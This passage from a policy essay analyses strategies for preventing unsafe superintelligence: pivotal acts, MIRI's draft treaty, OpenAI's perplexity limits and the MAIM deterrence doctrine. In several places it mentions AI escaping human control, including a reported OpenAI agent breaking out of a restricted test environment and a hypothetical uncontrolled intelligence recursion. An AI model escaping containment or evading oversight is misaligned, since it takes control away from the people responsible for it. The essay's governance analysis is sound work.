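A commenter on Raemon's post argued more generally that complex systems rarely become safe through one heroic intervention. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, each of which keeps failures from spreading, and only a few scenarios depend on heroic firefighters. A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI is unlike anything before it, so general lessons from other systems may not apply. The power station comparison depends on whether the first serious failure of an AGI could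 be contained. If it could, layers of protection would be the better approach, but Yudkowsky's argument assumes that it could not.

### Pressure inside the winning project

Thomas Cederborg (2024) argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that even if the pivotal act succeeds and no rival remains, the winners might still have to hurry because they would compete with one another.

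His main scenario is deliberately generous. A group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them, removes all danger from outside and keeps them calm and rational indefinitely. A majority of them can launch a Sovereign or take away a member's right to vote. They plan to spend a long time studying a popular proposal for the Sovereign's goals.

The group has been improving its enhancement method in stages and testing each new version on a quarter of its members. The members who received the latest version realize that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away the altered members' votes, so the altered members have a reason to push for an immediate launch. They may well persuade the rest, since they have the most advanced minds in the group.

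The danger is that the proposal has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg gives an example from work on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. One prominent version, which used a parliament to combine people's wishes, would have given extra influence to those who value hurting others for its own sake, and this flaw went unnoticed for years. Cederborg adds that the skill needed to build an AI that pursues a chosen goal may differ from the skill needed to judge the goal, just as the engineers who put people on the Moon were not necessarily good at predicting how the project would affect society.

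The story of the uploads is too detailed to be likely, but Cederborg has a simpler version that requires nothing exotic beyond the AI. An electorate controls the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign with a two-thirds vote. One group has the votes today, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority may decide to launch now, despite the risk of a hidden flaw, because it expects to lose the power to choose. Governments often make similar calculations, such as when they rush through a law before an election they expect to lose.

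Cederborg concludes that researchers should start examining possible goals for a Sovereign now. His argument also implies that the winners must be restrained, because an act that restrains only outsiders would leave the winners free to make the final mistake.

### What stays forbidden after the act

Destroying every advanced AI chip would achieve little unless somebody also prevented the recovery. The factories could make more chips, and if they were destroyed too, the engineers who knew how to build them would still be alive. Governments would also regard whoever had done it as an enemy, and might restart their AI projects with more money and greater secrecy.

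Chips are only part of the problem, because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. If an act destroyed 99.9% of the world's AI computing power and nobody replaced it, developers would make up the loss in six to seven years at the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, since 3^6 is 729 and 3^7 is 2,187. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But *AGI Ruin* accepts the underlying point that restraint by the leading powers only delays the danger unless both hardware and software progress stop worldwide.

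One forbidden outcome, the creation of a rival AGI, therefore leads to several forbidden acts.

| How the danger could return | What an enforcer would have to forbid | Whom this would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Factories make new AI chips | Unsupervised chip production | Chipmakers and governments |
| Developers learn to do more with less computing power | Some research on AI methods, and large unsupervised groups of ordinary computers | Researchers, universities and cloud companies |
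| Someone steals or copies the winning AI | Unauthorized copies | Everyone, including the winners' staff |
| A state tries to remove the enforcer | Attacks on the enforcer and its equipment | Governments and armed forces |
| The winners launch a flawed Sovereign | A launch before adequate study | The winners |

Preventing AGI everywhere has no natural end, which undermines one of the main reasons for choosing a limited task. A task AI is supposed to be safer because it finishes its work and stops, as it would after making two strawberries. If the AI does the enforcing, it must watch the whole world and respond to people who try to evade it, which makes it resemble Goertzel's Nanny. If people do the enforcing with the AI's help, they must keep giving it new orders. Arbital warns that a task AI would tempt its users for as long as they used it, whereas a Sovereign would tempt people mainly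 while they were building it.

Yudkowsky's proposal gives no date for the enforcement to end. According to the reply to Raemon, his examples allow a delay for "as long as needed", for instance until people can align a Sovereign. That could take centuries. Another reader of Raemon's post suggested ten years, in the hope that alignment will be much easier once researchers know what AGI looks like. But ten years, like Goertzel's 200, may not be long enough to finish the research.

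Solving alignment might not make it safe to lift the ban either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world in which AGIs reliably do what their owners want and nobody performs a pivotal act. More and more people would own self-improving systems, until one owner ordered a system to cause a disaster. In that world, lifting the ban would be safe only if defences had become strong enough to withstand a hostile owner, or if a Sovereign had taken over the job of stopping one. The people who controlled the first AGI would decide when either condition had been met, and they would give up supreme power by lifting the ban.

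## The draft treaty against superintelligence

Whoever carried out a pivotal act would also decide when to lift the ban on rival AGI projects. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would instead give that decision to governments, and it would take effect before anyone had built a superintelligence. Its fifteen articles include numbers for the main limits. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

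### How one ban becomes many

Article I forbids superintelligence and any activity that brings it materially closer. It covers such activity because nobody knows where the threshold is, so a laboratory might cross it by accident. The ban also has to work every time. The world has so far survived the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's failure to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

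Article IV limits the size of training runs because an inspector can't check whether an activity brings superintelligence closer. No training run may use more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must first hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22, anyone may train without approval. A technical body that runs the agreement from day to day can make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

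Inspectors can check these limits only if they know where the computers are, so Article V requires large clusters of AI chips to be moved into declared facilities. To keep new chips from undoing this, Article VI tracks each one from the factory to the facility and allows a cap on yearly production. Because declared chips could still do forbidden work, Article VII provides for resident inspectors, cameras and power meters, and lets inspectors rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow network cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more data traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let finished models run.

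Better algorithms would let developers do more with the computation the treaty still allows them, so Article VIII restricts research. The restrictions cover improved training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Some of this work could continue under supervision. The treaty would ban the rest, and member states could not fund, host, teach or publish it. A chemist could still develop an AI system for finding drugs, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general.

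A research ban also requires governments to monitor people. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some of their former employers' organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions know the basics, so a small group working on an entirely new approach would be much harder to notice.

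### What sixteen chips can do

The agreement leaves clusters unmonitored if they have no more computing power than sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware. The *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of full speed, sixteen of them perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations takes about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10^24 operations takes a hundred times as long, about five years.

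Scher and colleagues assume 50% of full speed and 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles the number of operations per second, so their times are about 40% as long.

| Operations | Rule in the draft | Sixteen H100s at 40%, 16-bit | Sixteen H100s at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Larger training runs need approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 | No larger run of further training on a finished model | 6 months | 10 weeks |
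| 10^24 | No larger training run of any kind | 5 years | 2 years |

The cluster limit mainly protects the ban at 10^24. Anyone trying to break that ban in secret would need either years of training on a cluster within the limit or a larger cluster, which would be illegal unless declared. The limit does much less to protect the 10^22 threshold, which the owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could pass within three weeks. The draft leaves this gap because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

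The middle row shows the treaty's weak point. Somebody could download a powerful, openly released model and retrain it to be more dangerous, rather than build one from scratch. With sixteen unregistered chips, the retraining would take ten weeks to six months to reach the legal limit.

Ten clusters of sixteen chips, hidden in ten buildings, could also work together and cut the five years to six months if their owner found an efficient way to link them. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to perform a job together, and it restricts research on training methods for scattered chips. Both rules would help, but the authors expect even a single cluster of under 100 chips to be difficult to find.

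All these times shorten as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain the paper cites, two years of unrestricted research would cut the computation needed for a given capability to a ninth, so sixteen chips could do in less than three months what now takes them two years. A single discovery can have almost as large an effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate the paper cites. The head of the technical body could therefore tighten the limits for thirty days without waiting for governments to agree.

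### Models that already exist

The limits are well below the scale at which developers already train models. MIRI reports an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, the first of them GPT-4, with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed maximum. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the maximum itself, 10^24, by the middle of that year. There are precedents for setting limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

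The AI draft would let companies keep their existing models and run them in monitored facilities. Nobody could recall every copy of the many models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The draft instead limits further training of older models, which it counts as "post-training" and caps at 10^23 operations. Within that limit, a company could probably adapt a model to a new job but could not greatly increase its general ability. Articles II and IV leave open whether several smaller runs on the same model would count together toward the cap, which a final text would have to settle.

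Old models might also improve without further training, because people find better ways of prompting them. The technical body would keep testing for this, though it could do little about a model already on thousands of private computers.

Leaving existing models alone was easier to defend in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that running them did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so inspectors would have to find out what each model was working on. Scher and colleagues concede that this is much harder than detecting whether somebody is training a new model, and that further delay could make it impossible.

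### Protective actions and withdrawal

If a state or company tries to build superintelligence anyway, Article XII allows any member to stop it by force. These "protective actions" include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres, and may target members or non-members. Except in an emergency, members must first try sanctions and other peaceful measures. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

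The paper cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both show that states are willing to attack a programme they fear. Article XII would have members promise in advance not to retaliate when another member attacks, which is more unusual. A non-member would have made no such promise, and if it had nuclear weapons, an air strike on its data centres could start the kind of war that the article's safeguards are meant to avoid. MAIM carries a similar danger, which the draft would reduce by giving states inspections and a shared rule to rely on before anyone considered an attack.

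An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review each protective action. The council acts only by consensus, so it could not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed. Challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, also need the council's consent, so China could block an inspection in China. Each of the two powers would then have to depend on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

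Article XV lets a member leave after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it remains a legitimate target for protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues know of no close precedent for such strict terms. They want to avoid a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches in each other's clusters so that either could permanently disable the other's.

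The agreement has no end date. The commentary, but not the articles, suggests conditions for lifting the ban, including a scientific consensus that alignment methods work. Formally, the council would have to amend the treaty to lift the ban, so either the United States or China could keep it in force against the wishes of everyone else. This protects against a hasty decision to resume development, but it could also lock in a ban that was meant to be temporary.

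### The case against the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign the treaty, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who understood it. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. In the meantime, the two countries could take smaller steps. They might first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, then set up hotlines and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

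Arms control has often developed in stages like these. But the reply is hard to reconcile with the proposal's argument for urgency, that chips are spreading and models are becoming harder to monitor. If the early stages took ten years, the last stage might no longer work. The plan probably depends on a shock that persuades both governments without doing irreversible damage.

A second worry is cheating. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes the AI company Anthropic as warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Scher and colleagues would look for the buildings and the chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. The chip supply chain is also narrow, since one company,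 TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. This approach works well for projects on the scale of today's leading laboratories but poorly for a small project with a much better algorithm, so the draft's verification depends on how well its research ban prevents such algorithms from being developed.

A stricter treaty could require destroying the chips and the factories. A country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. The draft treaty keeps the hardware because existing AI is useful, and it acknowledges that this would leave less warning.

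They are uneasy about banning research, which they say is normally a bad idea. They defend the ban on the grounds that limits on computation alone would fail as algorithms improved, and that there are precedents. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would face the same legal question, and far more people would have reason to raise it, because the methods are already in textbooks and private companies.

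The draft also gives the United States and China much more power than other members. India, for example, would lose access to AI chips if it stayed out, but joining would mean obeying amendments that those two countries could adopt without its vote. Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries lead in AI, that a small council can react faster, and that the council could admit other members later. These are reasons to expect such an arrangement, but they do little to show that other countries should find it fair.

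A broader objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. The paper argues that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This argument is stronger the sooner superintelligence would arrive. Tracking thousands of researchers is a small harm compared with that concentration of power if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under surveillance for decades before the surveillance prevented anything.

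### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

A year later, the leaders of OpenAI, one of the companies that the draft would restrain, made their own proposal. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

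MIRI's draft forbids superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Altman and Brockman would allow it but limit how far ahead of humanity it could get. Part of their reason, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. MIRI suggests a record of successful alignment research as one condition for lifting the ban, but such a record would not address this concern.

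They propose to measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that the other methods mainly make use of that intelligence.

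A limit on perplexity avoids one defect of MIRI's limits. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computation, the new run may fall below a limit on operations, but the model's perplexity will be as low as before. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computation for this reason. A developer can also monitor the loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

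The measure covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, but not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft would cover some of this improvement because it counts reinforcement learning as training.

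Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of the gap. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. A cap would also give those companies a new reason to concentrate on everything it left out.

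Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised similar objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself repeatedly without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that labs could use the extra time to find better training methods. These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but weaker reasons not to combine it with a limit on computation, since each would cover part of what the other misses.

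The larger gap in the OpenAI proposal is enforcement. Constantin notes that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. The proposal does suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary by Downes (2026), dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is accurate about the present text, which would not stop any particular training run, but harsh on the principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

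Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. According to Constantin, they say that OpenAI lost ground to competitors in September, when it paused work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a restricted test environment. A voluntary agreement would spread such delays among its members, but any laboratory that refused to join could still overtake them, whereas under MIRI's draft that laboratory would lose its chips.

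## Mutual deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's draft would take effect only after the United States and China had signed it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scheme, MAIM, that needs no signatures. They think states will try to stop each other because a government that sees a rival about to build superintelligence already has reasons to sabotage the project. If every government understands this, none has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence.

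Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a strategy for the period leading up to superintelligence. It offers little guidance for the world that comes after.

### Two ways to lose

A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting military and political superiority over everyone else. Nuclear weapons normally prevent this, since even a much weaker country can threaten an attacker's cities. But a superintelligence might locate every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence to stop whatever survived a first strike. The weaker state would then depend on the stronger one's goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence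 only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

If the project's owners lose control, the AI may kill people everywhere, including in a state that was only watching. The project also threatens that state's survival if the owners keep control, so the state has a reason to intervene without knowing which outcome is more likely.

The most plausible route to either ending is an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs designs its own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which together would supply the raw labour of a million people. Even if this workforce sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and colleagues think anyone who started a recursion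 at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it.

A government that fears losing might start one anyway. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials who expect a rival to dominate them might accept a greater than 10% chance of disaster.

A state will bid for superintelligence if p × G is greater than C, where p is its chance of success, G is the value it places on winning and C is what it expects to lose by trying. The threat of sabotage is supposed to change this calculation. Sabotage lowers p, and the danger of a wider conflict raises C. If a government values winning at 100 times what it expects to lose by trying, its rivals must push its chance of success below 1% to deter it.

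The possible responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They say they are describing a strategic situation, not calling for attacks.

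The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's AI project before the project is completed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

### Four prohibitions

| What must not happen | Whom this restrains | How states would prevent it |
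|---|---|---|
| A bid for strategic monopoly | Major powers | Threat of sabotage |
| An uncontrolled intelligence recursion | Major powers and their AI companies | Threat of sabotage, with inspections to show who is complying |
| Catastrophic AI capabilities in the hands of rogue actors | Terrorists and small pariah states | Chip tracking, protection of models and safeguards against misuse |
| Fortifying data centres against attack | Major powers | Formal understandings between rivals |

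The ban on recursion covers only full automation, so researchers may still use AI as an assistant. It is also temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that economic growth will improve relations between the powers, which could then run a slow recursion together, under joint supervision and with an agreement on sharing the benefits. They don't give a date or say how to tell when relations are good enough. MIRI's conditions for lifting its ban concern progress in alignment, whereas lifting this one depends at least as much on diplomacy.

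Threats may not deter terrorists, who are less predictable than states, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit their access to advanced chips and dangerous models. Governments would license and track the chips much as they track enriched uranium, and a chip could disable itself if it crossed a border without authorization. States would also agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. These measures would mainly buy time to stockpile protective equipment and repair vulnerable infrastructure.

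Under the rule against fortification, states would leave their most valuable computers exposed to attack. The rule is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because a state that felt safe from retaliation might strike first. Fortifying a data centre by building it underground would also be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, giving rivals years to interfere.

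"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that AI companies should protect their models against well-funded terrorists but not try to keep out the best foreign intelligence services, partly because doing so would mean losing the many Chinese researchers who work at American laboratories. But hacking tools spread, so a weakness that only a major power can exploit today may be within a criminal group's reach in a few years, especially if AI makes hacking easier.

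### What rivals may still do

MAIM permits a great deal of competition, including building drones in large numbers and using AI in cyberattacks and military command. Hendrycks and colleagues want explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, because a small AI error could otherwise start a "flash war" before anyone had time to intervene. They do not ask for a human to approve every engagement, since that person would soon be clicking "accept" without thinking.

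The paper also allows economic rivalry. It urges Western countries to make advanced chips at home, so that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would not cut off their supply, and the United States to make immigration easier for AI scientists. Companies may keep running ordinary AI services, which inspections are partly meant to protect from sabotage. AI agents may trade and make contracts if they take reasonable care, do not lie and stay loyal to the people they work for.

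Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that companies and armies may hand over decisions to AI one sensible step at a time, until nobody can switch the systems off without ruining the economy or losing a war. The paper proposes no prohibition against this. Its remedies, the legal duties on AI agents and better forecasting, would help people supervise AI but would not remove the pressure on each country to automate faster than its rivals. The rest of the strategy encourages that race.

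### Neither a pause nor a single winner

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Each power would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, with no way to check. This is a good objection to a voluntary promise but a weaker one to MIRI's later draft treaty, which provides for inspections and permits force against violators. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence could itself lead to an enforceable agreement, because states under threat of sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how early to stop. The draft treaty bans training runs smaller than those behind existing models, while MAIM lets progress continue until someone tries to automate AI research completely or to dominate everyone else.

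The opposite approach is to try to build superintelligence first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested a Manhattan Project to do this. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China could see such a facility by satellite and would respond before the project finished. They expect the typical outcome to be extreme escalation and the worst to be human extinction. Even a project that kept control of its AI and produced no decisive weapon could cause a crisis, because China would still regard it as an attempt at domination.

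By the same reasoning, MAIM would block some earlier proposals. A singleton that grew out of one country's victory would be a strategic monopoly, and a laboratory preparing a pivotal act would look to foreign governments like a bid for one. A joint international project might avoid this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues set the idea aside, remarking that policymakers have shown less interest in it, but that does not show that such a project would be less safe.

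### Red lines that are hard to see

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that will provoke a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed, and the first three concern this line. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the deterring side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. The other four are that the deterring side can carry out its threat, that it is willing to, that the penalty exceeds the rival's gain, and that the rival responds to the prospect of a penalty.

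MIRI argues that full automation of AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late and is reached gradually. A company could keep raising the share of its research that AI does without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

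*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, makes a related criticism by describing two kinds of mistake. American analysts might see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, prompting an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. The second mistake is easy to imagine, since DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If each side fears that the other will attack first, both have a reason to strike early on weak evidence. Spying could make this worse, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

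Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for telling what a neural network might do.

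Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If that proved wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the power grid to test the threat. Similarly, courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably".

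Vague threats can work, but vagueness is more of a problem when the two sides can't see how close they are to the line. Everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out half of the United States, whereas a recursion would begin inside a building and might look like ordinary software development. MIRI proposes drawing the line at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, the approach its draft treaty later took. This would make violations easier to see but would also delay much useful AI.

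### Whether the threat is credible

Even a clear red line achieves little if the sabotage would fail. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if somebody corrupts the latest version. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but AI progress continued at a slower pace. These were only a few games, but they illustrate the problem. If a state expects to dominate the world, a delay may not lower p × G enough to stop it. Its rivals would then have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

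The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney centre their critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, on the danger of war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of provoking a nuclear war. They might also doubt that domination was coming. The American lead was only about six months when Wildeford and Delaney wrote, China could probably steal a model it could not build, and its nuclear forces might survive an AI-assisted attack. Governments also regard training an AI as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

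Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes will change once officials understand the stakes, and that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber forces already prepare for operations against rivals' technology and need little encouragement. This makes espionage and minor sabotage quite believable, but it is weaker support for the more severe steps on the escalation ladder, where a president or party leader would have to accept a real chance of war to prevent a danger their advisers might still dispute.

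*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, questions whether the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to halt its AI programme. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, it argues that the state loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. This objection is strongest for covert sabotage that ruins a training run but leaves the computers intact. It is weaker for physical attacks, because a state that halts voluntarily keeps its data centres and can use them for other work.

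Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky methods than a recursion, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also reject the RAND paper's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the attempt to dominate everyone as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They concede that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting the leaders, but they blame the race, not MAIM. They are partly right, since the race would create fear even without a theory of deterrence, but a doctrine that legitimises sabotage could still make governments quicker to use it.

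RAND researchers have since proposed ways to reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient so that the country could get through the transition without an all-out race. Their proposal conflicts with MAIM's rule against fortification. Hendrycks and colleagues think protected projects frighten rivals into striking before it is too late, while Frelinger and Mueller think protection makes a strike less worthwhile. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a state protects, since a hardened laboratory working on superintelligence might threaten rivals in a way that a hardened power grid does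 not. Drexler's defensive stability relies on a similar distinction between protection and threat.

### Many switches and one institution

A 2026 proposal would combine deterrence by many states with a shared institution to address a competitive pressure that MAIM leaves in place. Two countries with equally good AI could still race to automate their factories, ministries and armies, and the one that kept more humans in charge might fall behind. The proposal would place most of the world's advanced computing power in a few monitored sites under an international organization. The organization would develop AI there, share the resulting technology among its members and monitor how they used it.

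The organization could enforce its rules by cutting off a member's access to advanced models and, in grave cases, to computing power. The member states would also hold remote switches that could shut down computing sites, and a minority of perhaps 30% could use them. In a body of 40 members, any 12 could halt a dangerous project even if the organization's leaders supported it. As a last resort, a state could still attack a site on its own. This part of MAIM would remain if someone captured the institution.

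This would remove a weakness of MIRI's draft, which lets either the United States or China block action against itself. But 12 governments could also threaten a shutdown to extract money or favours from the other 28. The organization would also have a far larger mandate than anything in the original MAIM, since it would watch all contact between its AI systems and the outside world. Dishonest leaders could do great harm before the members agreed to act.

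Under the proposal, European countries could start with a smaller coalition and press the leading powers to join, partly by announcing in advance which AI developments they would treat as threats. The United States would have to give up exclusive control of its largest advantage, and it might see the announcements as blackmail. The plan is more plausible if the United States already fears losing the race or losing control of its own AI.

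### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have taken small steps that fit MAIM's advice on communication. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 and called for keeping AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that on 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped in one country and damaged computers in the other, and the damage looked like a deliberate attack.

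The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This may cause confusion, because it gives every AI system the name that MIRI and Hendrycks reserve for the most dangerous kind. The American written record is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), which has none of the legal force of a treaty.

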